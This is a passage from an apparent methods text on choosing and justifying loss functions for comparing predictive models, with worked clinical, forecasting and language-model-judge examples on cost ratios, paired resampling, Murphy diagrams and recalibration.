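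The patients' median for cancer was also the highest number offered, so it partly reflects where the questions stopped. A quarter of all participants refused to trade at any number, and 27 of these 30 were patients. Of the 47 participants who at first accepted even the worst false-alarm rate for cancer, 16 changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the possible harms.

An evaluator can check such an answer by working out what it implies. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 people have cancer. The standard scan finds 8.5 of them on average and gives about 250 false alarms. Giving everybody a colonoscopy instead would find the other 1.5, assuming that colonoscopy misses none, and would cause about 4,740 more unnecessary procedures, or 3,160 for each extra cancer found. Somebody who would accept 4,250 per extra cancer should therefore want to skip the scan and give everybody a colonoscopy, while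 somebody who would accept only 1,250 should not. Patients who see this calculation may keep their answer or revise it, and either way the evaluator has a better reason to use it.

### Choosing between tables of errors

People often find it easier to choose between two results than to state a ratio. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) based a procedure called metric elicitation on such choices. For example, a doctor sees two tables of correct and incorrect diagnoses and says which is better, and a search algorithm uses the answers to choose the next tables.

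Suppose a model estimates the risk of illness for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Each threshold for treatment gives a different combination of errors.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (treat everybody) | 0 | 900 |
| 6.25% | 7 | 207 |
| 12.5% | 16 | 116 |
| 18.75% | 24 | 74 |
| 25% | 31 | 51 |
| 37.5% | 40 | 30 |
| 50% | 49 | 19 |
| 75% | 68 | 8 |
| 100% (treat nobody) | 100 | 0 |

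The doctor sees only the errors, two rows at a time. In the first round, the algorithm shows the doctor neighbouring rows from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The doctor prefers the errors at 25% to those at 0% and 50%, so the best threshold must be below 50%. In the second round, the doctor prefers 12.5% to 0% and 25%, so the best threshold must be below 25%. In the third, the doctor prefers 12.5% to both 6.25% and 18.75%, so the best threshold lies between them.

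The last two choices also put limits on the cost ratio. Lowering the threshold from 18.75% to 12.5% avoids 8 misses and adds 42 false alarms. The doctor wanted this, so a miss must be worse than 5.25 false alarms. Lowering it again to 6.25% would avoid 9 more misses and add 91 false alarms. The doctor didn't want that, so a miss must be less bad than about 10.1 false alarms. Doctors with ratios of 6 and 9 would both have answered in this way, although the first should use test Q and the second test P. The clinic therefore needs at least one more round. (If P and Q were the only candidates, it could simply show the doctor their two tables. A ratio is more useful when there are many models to compare, or when the doctor might favour one of them for other reasons.)

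Each round halves the range, so ten times the precision takes only three or four more rounds. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. However, they assume that the doctor's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the two kinds of correct diagnosis, or a ratio of such sums. They also assume that the doctor makes mistakes only when two tables are almost equally good. The search never returns to a half it has discarded, so a careless answer in the first round can permanently exclude the true ratio. They count the search as successful if it comes close to the doctor's true weights under some suitable measure of distance. Choosing that measure again means choosing a loss, as Hennig and Kutlukaya's argument implies.

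Four years later, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reported the first trial with people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They asked ten people to compare the results of cancer tests in this way. All ten knew which kind of error they considered worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The procedure still gave each of them a ratio. In 15 further comparisons per person, the ratio predicted more than 85% of the choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. The study did not compare this with a simpler method, and some of the extra comparisons may have been easy to predict with almost any ratio. The participants were 25 to 28 years old, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare, so their ratios don't show what doctors or patients would choose.

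A table of errors leaves out much of what people may care about, such as a model's speed or running cost. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the approach to trade-offs that involve more than accuracy.

### Working backwards from past decisions

If people have been making a decision for years, you may be able to infer the weight from their records. A doctor who treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk is acting as if a miss were between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show that only the uncertain cases help with this kind of inference. If the doctor treats patients with a 90% risk and sends home those with a 1% risk, the ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 99. The number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the precision wanted, and fewer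 are needed when more cases fall near the threshold.

Laidlaw and Russell see two advantages over asking questions. Records are often easier to get than an expert's time, and people may judge an abstract comparison differently from a case in front of them. But the method assumes that the analyst knows the risks the doctor was weighing. If a doctor sent a patient home believing the risk was 5%, the ratio can be as high as 19, but if the doctor believed it was 20%, the ratio can be no higher than 4. Doctors may also overlook a symptom or follow a crude rule. Laidlaw and Russell show that the analyst can sometimes recover the ratio even then, provided the doctor chose the best rule within some limited set. Past decisions also reflect crowded wards and fear of lawsuits, not just the patients' interests, so a loss based on those decisions will reward models for continuing old habits, including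 any the hospital wants to change.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the same idea to language models. They gave GPT-5 (in two settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout simplified medical cases and asked for the probability of illness and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the cost ratios that best explained the decisions. The ratios the models stated when asked about the task in general matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the estimated ratios matched 61% to 82%. This comparison favours the estimated ratios, which were fitted to those same decisions. The estimated ratios also changed substantially when the prompt included a probability, so a ratio inferred from one way of presenting cases may not hold for another.

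This is a reason to be cautious about letting a language model choose the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a model to weight scoring rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a text. The model compares the importance of every pair of criteria, revises inconsistent answers and turns the results into weights. These weights improved the accuracy of predicted preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. But a list of 20 criteria requires 190 comparisons, and the model may not know enough to judge importance in a specialised field such as healthcare. Better agreement with typical preferences is useful evidence for weights meant to predict those preferences, but weaker evidence for weights meant to represent a particular hospital's priorities.

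When people have rated items both on each criterion and overall, the weights can be estimated by regression. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that this can make the wrong criterion appear more important if the true judgement isn't a weighted sum. They cite a study of how people would prioritise patients for kidney transplants, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Their method assumes only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall judgement, and it stays close to a weighted sum if the data support one. When they applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a paper's contribution predicted the overall score far better than its soundness or presentation did. This result describes how reviewers scored papers, which may not be how the conference wants them to score papers.

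### When users want different weights

All of these methods can give different answers for different people. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* summarises a US survey from 2000 in which 80% of respondents would accept 100 false alarms for each life saved, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. In the trial by Ali and colleagues, the ten participants' ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31.

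The result of averaging such answers depends on whether one averages the ratios or the thresholds. The mean of the ten ratios is 10.5, which favours test P. Converting each ratio into a threshold first gives a mean threshold of 15.5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 5.5 and favours test Q. Averaging the ratios treats the harm of a false alarm as equal for everybody, so the two people with a ratio of 31 dominate. Averaging the thresholds treats the combined harm of one miss and one false alarm as equal for everybody, so no one person can dominate to the same degree. The ten people's answers don't show which assumption is right, because nobody compared their own losses with anybody else's.

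This choice is unnecessary if every weight in the range gives the same winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes naming a winner only if it wins under every weighting that the stated aims allow. In the paper's example, one answer to a travel question offers two options and mentions the cost, while another is shorter and recommends a single option. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one acceptable weighting and loses by the same margin under another, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. By this rule, a clinic whose doctors' ratios range from 8 to 20 should choose P, while one whose doctors' ratios range from 5 to 20 can't name a winner yet.

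The second clinic still has to use some test. Pan and colleagues allow it to add an assumption, such as equal weights, as long as it says so. Added assumptions make the verdicts less reliable. In one set of human ratings, narrowing the range of weights decided 2.5 percentage points more of the comparisons, but the new verdicts disagreed with the raters' overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on some.

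Automated judges often add their own assumption about how to trade off criteria. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact results on five criteria and told them to name no winner when the criteria conflicted. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models named one anyway in 9% to 81% of conflicts. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But better reasoning can't supply a weight that nobody has specified. Even GPT-6.1-sol often chose a winner without stating its assumption when the instructions left the trade-off open.

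If users don't need to agree, they can each have their own ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a leaderboard of language models on which users decide how much each type of prompt counts. But the underlying score is always the share of comparisons a model wins, and someone choosing a model for mathematics might prefer to count correct answers.

### A standard for justifying a loss

A custom loss should come with enough explanation for a critic to find its weak point. In practice, the evaluator should do five things:

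1. State the aim in ordinary words.
2. Give a reason for each term and each number in the formula.
3. Name what the loss ignores.
4. Test it on invented cases where the right answer is obvious.
5. Publish it before anyone sees the results.

The restaurant loss does well on the first three. Each part of the formula follows from what the chain wanted or how its managers could react to a bad surprise. Hennig and Kutlukaya also acknowledge that they treated overestimates and underestimates alike and used turnover data when profit would have been more relevant.

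The loss can favour predicting one of two possible outcomes over predicting their mean, an effect they don't discuss. Suppose a site will have a turnover of either 80 or 120, with equal probability. With a limit of 20%, predicting the mean of 100 has an expected loss of 0.034, while predicting 80 has an expected loss of 0.020. Favouring one outcome may be acceptable to a chain that opens dozens of branches and wants as many close predictions as possible, but it would be dangerous for an owner about to put everything into one branch.

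Stating a weight openly does not justify it. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) treats a missed case as equal to 5 false alarms in most of its examples, which gives a threshold of about 17%. For deaths in intensive care it uses 10 false alarms, which gives a threshold of about 9%. The paper presents its recommendations as illustrations of how conclusions depend on the trade-off. This is an honest use of made-up weights, but a hospital would need to replace them with its own.

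The ViEWS forecasting competition shows what can go wrong without the fourth step. Entrants forecast the change in monthly deaths from armed conflict in Africa, measured on a log scale, with positive values meaning escalation. The organisers had announced MSE in advance, but they also used a new score, TADDA, because getting the direction wrong seemed especially bad. TADDA is the absolute error plus a penalty if the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to 0.048. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the edge of the band. No entry beat a model that always predicted no change.

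Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explain why TADDA can favour a forecast of almost no change even when a large rise is likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the log-change will be 1, meaning that deaths nearly triple, and a 40% chance that it will be −0.5, a fall of about 40%. The expected TADDA score is 0.86 for predicting the mean, 0.4, and 0.80 for predicting no change. The forecast with the best expected score is 0.048, a rise of about 5%, which is at the edge of the band. Any larger forecast risks the penalty.

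The scoring committee decided to rely mainly on MSE. TADDA had a reasonable aim, and cautious forecasts would be the right response if a false prediction of escalation did as much harm as its penalty implied. But the committee clearly didn't want such forecasts, and the organisers could have found out beforehand that TADDA would reward them by spending half an hour scoring invented cases.

### Why forecasters need to know the loss in advance

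Bracher and colleagues also tested the effect of tailoring forecasts to the score used to evaluate them. They built a simple model from the last nine months of deaths in each country and derived two sets of forecasts from it, one suited to MSE and one to TADDA. The table gives average scores for 2017 to 2019, where lower is better.

| Forecast | MSE | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| ViEWS ensemble, built for MSE | 0.559 | 0.385 |
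| Simple model, suited to MSE | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, suited to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The two middle rows use the same information about the future. The forecasts suited to TADDA beat the no-change model on that score, but the ensemble did not. Most contestants had prepared for MSE, so their poor TADDA scores are weak evidence that they lacked knowledge.

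This is why Gneiting wants forecasters to know either the scoring function or the summary they should report. Otherwise, a ranking mixes how much they know with how well they guessed what the evaluator wanted. Gneiting's example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including squared error and absolute percentage error. No method can minimise both of these, because they have different best predictions. Gneiting suggests that administrators or politicians name the quantity they want. In a contest with several such measures, entrants should be allowed to submit a different forecast for each.

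Disclosing the loss encourages forecasters to tailor their predictions to it. The evaluator should want this if the loss expresses the aim well. If tailoring produces absurd results, the loss needs repair. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) examines scores that give every constant forecast the same expected result, a property that sounds fair. Meteorologists increasingly use these scores for machine-learning forecasts, although earlier work had generally not specified what kind of forecast they encourage.

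### Are custom losses arbitrary?

Hennig and Kutlukaya accept that the weights in a custom loss are subjective, meaning that no formal rule leads to a single justified answer, but they don't consider them arbitrary. Experts can discuss a weight, support it with knowledge of the subject and agree on it, even if another group could reasonably settle on a different one.

Standard losses contain weights as well. Accuracy, for example, weights misses and false alarms equally. Hennig and Kutlukaya complain that referees demand justifications and sensitivity analyses for a carefully designed loss but accept squared error without comment. The complaint is fair, but it shows only that both kinds of loss need a defence. A custom weight that nobody can explain is no better than a default, as they acknowledge. If there are good reasons for a loss to grow faster than the error but none for any particular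 shape, they recommend using squared error because people already accept it, and stating plainly that this is why.

A more serious danger is that a researcher can sometimes reach a desired result by tuning the loss, as Hennig and Kutlukaya concede. In their own case, raising the limit from 10% to 20% moved the MM-estimator from fourth place to first. They had no favourite to promote, but readers couldn't have known that if the study had been less open. A standard loss leaves less room for tuning, but a researcher can still choose among several standard losses after seeing the results. Vesco and colleagues used 13 scores to evaluate the ViEWS entries. Publishing the loss in advance prevents most of the problem for both custom and standard losses. If the loss has to change later, the evaluator can report the results under both versions and explain why it changed.

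Custom losses also make it harder to compare studies. If one hospital counts a miss as 9 false alarms and another as 20, a review can't compare their total losses directly. Using a shared loss only partly solves this, because the MSE will be higher on a volatile series than on a stable one even if the forecaster is just as skilled. Still, it is easy to report a standard loss next to the custom one. It is even more useful to publish the predictions themselves or, for yes-or-no decisions, the numbers of misses and false alarms at each threshold. From the counts for tests P and Q, a reader who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms can calculate total losses of 360 and 545 and choose P, whatever ratio the original evaluators preferred.

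## Checking whether the winner depends on chance or on the exact loss

Fixing the loss in advance determines how the models are compared, but the winner can still be the wrong choice, because a different sample of cases or an equally defensible loss might have produced a different winner. More data reduces only the dependence on the sample.

### Comparing models on the same cases

Suppose an agency tests two models of weekly demand at eight clinics, for 25 weeks at each. The table gives the average loss at each clinic.

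| Clinic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 7 | 11 | 30 | 16 | 14.00 |
| Model E | 7 | 10 | 13 | 24 | 8 | 15 | 27 | 18 | 15.25 |
| D minus E | −2 | −1 | +1 | −4 | −1 | −4 | +3 | −2 | −1.25 |

D has the lower mean and wins at six of the eight clinics. Clinic 7 is hard for both models and clinic 1 is easy for both, but this doesn't show which model is better. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by using only the differences in the bottom row. Their standard deviation is 2.38, so the standard error of their mean (the typical size of its chance error) is 2.38/√8 = 0.84. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −3.24 to 0.74. Treating the two rows as unrelated samples would make the interval about four times as wide.

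Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that D is better, but D's advantage could be as large as 3.2, so the test doesn't show that the models are equally good either. D is still the better bet if both cost the same to run. If the agency already uses E and switching is expensive, it has a reason to collect more data first.

The agency has 200 weekly forecasts from each model, but 25 weeks at one clinic are not 25 independent tests. If D suits clinic 4 for some lasting reason, each week's result there mostly repeats the earlier ones. Counting every week separately can therefore make the standard error too small. If the 200 weekly differences have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error would fall to 6/√200 = 0.42, and the interval, −2.09 to −0.41, would no longer include zero.

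Resampling by group avoids this mistake. The analyst draws eight clinics at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all 25 weeks of results from both models for each clinic drawn. The analyst repeats this several thousand times, computing the mean difference each time, and the middle 95% of those mean differences gives the interval. With as few as eight groups, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow. If the differences between clinics stayed similar, the agency would need about 17 clinics for the interval to exclude zero. Adding more weeks at the same eight clinics would help much less.

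The right group to resample depends on where the agency will use the model. If the model will go to new clinics, the agency should resample clinics. If the model will serve only these eight clinics, the uncertainty is about future weeks, and the agency should resample whole weeks, or runs of neighbouring weeks, because one outbreak can affect every clinic at once.

The same issues arise in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing the models' scores on each question and grouping related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and grouping by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping raised it by only a tenth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same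 question aren't independent. It also cites a finding that typical language model evaluations understate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

A language model can also give a different answer each time it gets the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models that solve about half of them can detect only differences of 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the models' results on each question lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, but does not remove the noise from the choice of questions.

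Adding questions to a test does not reduce the variation in scores that comes from the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that uncertainty intervals ignoring this variation become less trustworthy as the number of questions grows. Repeating the test with several prompts and judges gives a more realistic interval.

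When an evaluation compares many models, the winner usually ranks first partly by luck, so its lead tends to shrink in a new test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to any number of models.

### Why ranking losses can need more data

MSE uses a separate error for every item, but BPR gives only one value for each period. In the Massachusetts test by Heuton and colleagues, 1,620 census tracts over two years gave 3,240 squared errors but only two values of BPR. The squared errors weren't independent, but two values are hardly enough to estimate uncertainty. Resampling tracts within a year is a poor remedy, because a high-count tract drawn twice would take up two of the 100 places. It would be better to test on several past years, forecasting each from earlier data only.

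Items close to the cutoff often have nearly equal values, so a little noise can change which of them make the list. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, found that the overlap between top-k lists is much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's τ, which uses all pairs. When they applied their method to cancer studies that rank genes, they found that the lists of top genes were very unreliable and that getting reasonably stable lists would have required much larger experiments than anyone had run.

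With a pairwise loss, the number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence. Six sites form 15 pairs but provide only six outcomes. Pairs with nearly equal true values add little except noise. Cooper and colleagues, who compare critiques of the same text, warn that their results are still somewhat noisy because few of the texts have a good spread of strong and weak critiques.

A ranking loss, such as a count of misordered pairs, may be less noisy than squared error when a few extreme outcomes make up most of the squared error, as in the spare-part shop. An evaluator can check this by subsampling. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026), a paper on search metrics, draws 300 random subsamples of queries at each of many sizes and records how often a test detects a difference between two systems, which shows how many queries each metric needs. But needing the fewest cases isn't enough reason to choose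 a loss, since a loss can be very good at detecting differences that don't matter.

### Sweeping the range of defensible weights

The winner may also depend on a cost ratio, a k or a budget that nobody can specify exactly. A sensitivity sweep repeats the comparison over the whole range of defensible values and reports where the winner changes. It should include the sampling error at each setting, because otherwise a change caused by noise can look like a real trade-off.

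In the clinic example, P avoided 15 more misses than Q but caused 115 more false alarms, and the winner changed when a miss was 7.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Every patient took both tests, so the comparison is paired. Suppose that P alone detected 20 of the ill patients and Q alone detected 5, and that P alone gave false alarms for 130 healthy patients and Q alone for 15. If a miss is as bad as r false alarms, P's total loss minus Q's is 115 − 15r, with a standard error of about √(130 + 23r²).

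| Cost ratio r | P's cost minus Q's | 95% interval | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 34 to 106 | Q |
| 5 | 40 | −12 to 92 | Unclear |
| 9 | −20 | −107 to 67 | Unclear |
| 15 | −110 | −252 to 32 | Unclear |
| 25 | −260 | −495 to −25 | P |

The data are enough to choose between the tests only for ratios below about 4.5 or above about 21. Doctors who agree on a ratio of 9 need data from more patients before they can be confident in P. But if their ratios range from 3 to 25, no single test is best for all of them, however many patients are studied.

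A sweep can also show that a disagreement about weights doesn't matter. In the allocation scores for 3 January 2022, weighting all budgets equally rearranged the middle of the table. When Gerding and colleagues gave most weight to budgets near 15,000, only one pair of models changed order. CU-select came first every time. An agency choosing a single model could therefore have ignored how the budgets were weighted, but with only one day of data, CU-select's lead could still have been due to chance.

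Some losses are much more sensitive to such settings than others. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) varies the number of top genes on which models are scored. Rankings by precision changed often, while rankings by numerical accuracy were fairly stable except at the smallest numbers of genes. The paper reports how many places a model moves on average and how often the winner changes, and both figures would be useful in any sweep.

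### Murphy diagrams

For losses that suit the mean, a Murphy diagram covers every possible weighting at once. Ehm and colleagues build it from the simple losses described earlier, in which an investor buys whenever the prediction is above a price θ. In the six-site example, θ could be the minimum number of people needing help that makes a visit worthwhile. An agency with enough staff would visit every site whose prediction is above θ.

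1. Choose a threshold θ.
2. For each item, calculate the elementary score. It is |y − θ| if θ lies between the prediction x and the outcome y, because the prediction then leads to the wrong action, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the scores over all items, separately for each model.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and plot the averages against θ, with one curve per model.

The table gives some points on the curves for the three models, using totals instead of averages.

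| Threshold θ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

For example, if the threshold is 5.5, the agency skips site 2 because Model A predicts 5 people there, but the site has 9, so the agency loses 3.5. It visits site 3 because the model predicts 6, but the site has 4, so it loses another 1.5.

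The area under each curve is half the total squared error. It is 10 for both A and C, so they tie on MSE. But A's losses all occur at thresholds between 4 and 9, and C's all occur at thresholds between 1 and 4. An agency that would make a visit for three people should use A, and one that would visit only for six or more should use C.

One model dominates another if its curve is never above the other's, so no loss for the mean can rank it lower. Ehm and colleagues show that, for a given set of test data, we only need to compare the curves at each prediction and just below it, because the difference between the curves is a straight line between those points. None of the three models dominates another. Even B, whose MSE is more than ten times as high as the others', beats C at low thresholds and A at thresholds of 5.5 and 8.

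A model that dominates for the mean can still be worse for other kinds of decision. A model that tripled every true value would do no better than A at any threshold, so A would dominate it. But an agency with staff for two sites would still pick the right pair using the tripled values, and it wouldn't using A's predictions. A Murphy diagram therefore can't replace a sweep over k.

The diagram needs error bands too. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of US recessions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those of a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey's curve was lower at every threshold, but the bands showed a clear advantage only at low thresholds. In Patton's comparison of inflation surveys, professionals did better at low thresholds and consumers at high ones, but the 95% bands for the difference included zero at every threshold. The curves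 may have crossed because the consumers' forecasts better matched the high inflation of the years up to 1992.

These bands apply to one threshold at a time, so checking the whole curve gives more chances to find a difference that isn't real. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, therefore test each threshold and then correct for the number of tests. Their null hypothesis is that one method dominates the other, so failing to reject it doesn't prove dominance.

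### What to conclude when the curves cross

The Murphy curves of two models usually cross. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* links these crossings to those of Lorenz curves, and notes that Lorenz curves which never cross are very rare in practice. When two Murphy curves cross, the better model depends on the threshold, so the next step is to find out which thresholds the users have. If they all lie on one side of the crossing, the choice is as clear as if one model dominated. If they lie on both sides, the evaluator should report the crossing point and let users choose, or choose a model and state which users it favours.

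*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives an artificial example with an ideal forecaster and several flawed ones. The ideal forecaster ranks first under every strictly proper score, but the order of the others depends on which thresholds count. If only thresholds near 20% count, a forecaster who adds random noise to the right probabilities beats two who distort them. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the ranking of two real systems for predicting solar flares also depends on how the thresholds are weighted.

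Curves that cross only once still allow a fairly general conclusion. A and C tie when all thresholds have equal weight, and A is better at low thresholds. Any loss whose weights fall steadily as θ rises therefore favours A, and any loss whose weights rise steadily favours C. The Poisson loss has falling weights, proportional to 1/θ, and gives totals of 1.67 for A and 4.56 for C. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* proves a result of this kind for calibrated models. An evaluator who can't give exact weights may at least know whether mistakes matter more at high or low values, which can be enough to choose between two models whose curves cross only once.

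### Recalibrating models before comparing them

A model can lose a comparison only because its numbers are on the wrong scale. Recalibration means learning a correction from past predictions and outcomes, then applying it to new predictions. For Model B, the correction would be to divide by two, after which it would be perfect. The expected squared error of a prediction x splits into two parts:

E[(x − Y)²] = E[(x − E[Y | x])²] + E[Var(Y | x)]

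Here E[Y | x] is the average outcome among cases with prediction x. The first part is miscalibration, which a perfect correction of the predictions would remove. The second part is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same prediction, which no correction can reduce.

Cooper and colleagues describe a model that rates each critique 0 or 1 and matches the human rating, also 0 or 1, 80% of the time. If it is equally reliable for both ratings, its MSE is 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from miscalibration. Changing its 0s to 0.2 and its 1s to 0.8 lowers the MSE to 0.16, although the model is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. They also point out that the loss of a model with little understanding depends heavily on how well it guesses the average rating, a skill they don't want to measure. For some purposes, they suggest recalibrating the models before ranking them.

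This removes an irrelevant handicap if users will make the same correction, or if nobody told the models how to use the scale. But it hides a real fault if people will use the numbers uncorrected. Someone ordering supplies from Model B's raw predictions would still buy too much, and a risk on the wrong scale could mislead a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

The test should therefore include any correction that users will make. If a hospital will have 200 past cases for recalibrating a model, the evaluator should also recalibrate it on about 200 cases, which must be separate from the test cases. If the two sets overlap, a flexible correction can fit the test outcomes and make a poor model look good. If some users will recalibrate and others won't, the evaluator should report the loss both before and after recalibration.

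Recalibration usually preserves the order of the predictions, so it rarely affects ranking losses. But a correction that works in steps can create ties, and separate corrections for each region can change how sites in different regions rank against each other.

### Reporting several losses without averaging them

One loss is enough if the predictions serve one decision and the harm from each kind of error is reasonably clear. Several are useful if the predictions have several uses or the users are unknown. Ehm and colleagues mention weather centres, whose forecasts serve many communities, and cases where the costs are confidential. Gerding and colleagues doubt that a single score could suit everyone who uses epidemic forecasts, and suggest that forecasting hubs add scores based on specific decisions. A report should state what each loss is for. The evaluator should announce the losses in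 advance and name the one that will decide the winner.

Averaging the losses to get an overall winner requires weighting them, which reporting them separately avoids. For the six sites, A has a pairwise error rate of 0.07 and misses 26% of the best possible reach, while C has an error rate of 0.40 and misses none. With equal weights, A wins with an average of 0.16 against C's 0.20, but C would win if reach had more than 56% of the weight. Changing the unit of a loss can also change the winner. If the agency measured missed reach in people, A would miss 5 and C would miss none, and this difference would dominate the average, so C would win easily.

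Averaging ranks avoids the problem of combining losses with different units, but it treats a tiny lead as equal to a huge one. Including two similar losses doubles the weight of whatever they both measure, and an unstable loss can affect the whole average. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* warns that disagreement among its four metrics can bias scores that combine them.

Counting wins also ignores chance. Miller gives an invented example of two language models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points in programming and 2.7 in multilingual arithmetic, while Galleon leads by 2.5 in mathematics, so Dreadnought wins two tests to one. But the confidence intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero. Galleon's lead on the mathematics test, which has 5,000 questions, has an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points and is the only lead that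 chance is unlikely to explain.

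## A full example: scoring language models that rate arguments

In a September 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues explain why they distrusted squared error for scoring language models that rate arguments, and what they used instead. They had to make most of the choices discussed so far, and some models rank differently under their two losses.

### What the ratings are for

The researchers want language models to get better at helping people with conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. Nobody has an answer key for these questions or an agreed way to settle them, so the researchers ask models to judge arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to a particular essay is a good one.

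The dataset has 442 texts, called positions, and 951 critiques of them, about half of them by language models. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on the claims under attack;
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness, or how much of the critique is true;
- clarity, or how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning;
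- dead weight, or how much of it adds nothing to the argument;
- single issue, or whether it sticks to one point;
- an overall rating.

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other experts also rated some of them. A language model judge then rates the same critiques, and a loss function compares its ratings with Cooper's.

One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Cooper gave the critique an overall rating of 0, but the judge Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

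How much this mistake matters depends on what somebody will do with the rating. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early version, says the aim is to get useful AI help with conceptual safety research sooner, relative to AI's general abilities. That aim doesn't specify which decision the ratings should support. A user might want to pick the better of two objections to a draft, filter out weak critiques, or test whether a new model can write strong ones. The paper doesn't settle on one of these uses, and the researchers say they are not yet sure which metric is best.

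### Three objections to squared error

The first objection is that MSE rewards hedging, as in the earlier example of a judge that is right 80% of the time. The table compares two versions of that judge with three judges that give every critique the same rating. It assumes 30% of critiques deserve a 1 and the rest a 0, which is close to the dataset's average overall rating of just over 0.3.

| Judge (lower is better) | MSE | Average absolute error | Pairwise ranking error rate |
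|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, answers 0 or 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right 80% of the time, answers 0.17 or 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Always answers 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Always answers 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Hedging is legitimate if somebody will read the ratings as probabilities, because 0.83 then reflects the model's uncertainty more accurately than 1. But it makes no difference to a user who only wants to know which of two critiques is better.

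MSE also rewards a judge for matching the average rating, the skill that Cooper and colleagues didn't want to measure. A judge that always answers 0.3 does almost as well as the first judge in the table, and it would beat a similar judge that was right only 75% of the time. A judge that always answers 0.6 is no worse at telling good arguments from bad than one that always answers 0.3, but its MSE is 0.09 higher. Among real models, only a few frontier models had a lower MSE than a constant guess at the dataset's average, though that guess has an unfair advantage because it is calculated from the same ratings used to score it.

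Their third objection is that easy, weak critiques can outweigh the strong ones in the score. Suppose a position has one excellent critique, which deserves a 1, and 29 weak ones, which deserve 0.05. Judge X gives the excellent critique 1 and all the others 0.25. Judge Y gives everything 0.05. Y has the lower MSE, 0.030 against 0.039, although it rated the excellent critique no higher than the weak ones. Adding more weak critiques would increase Y's lead.

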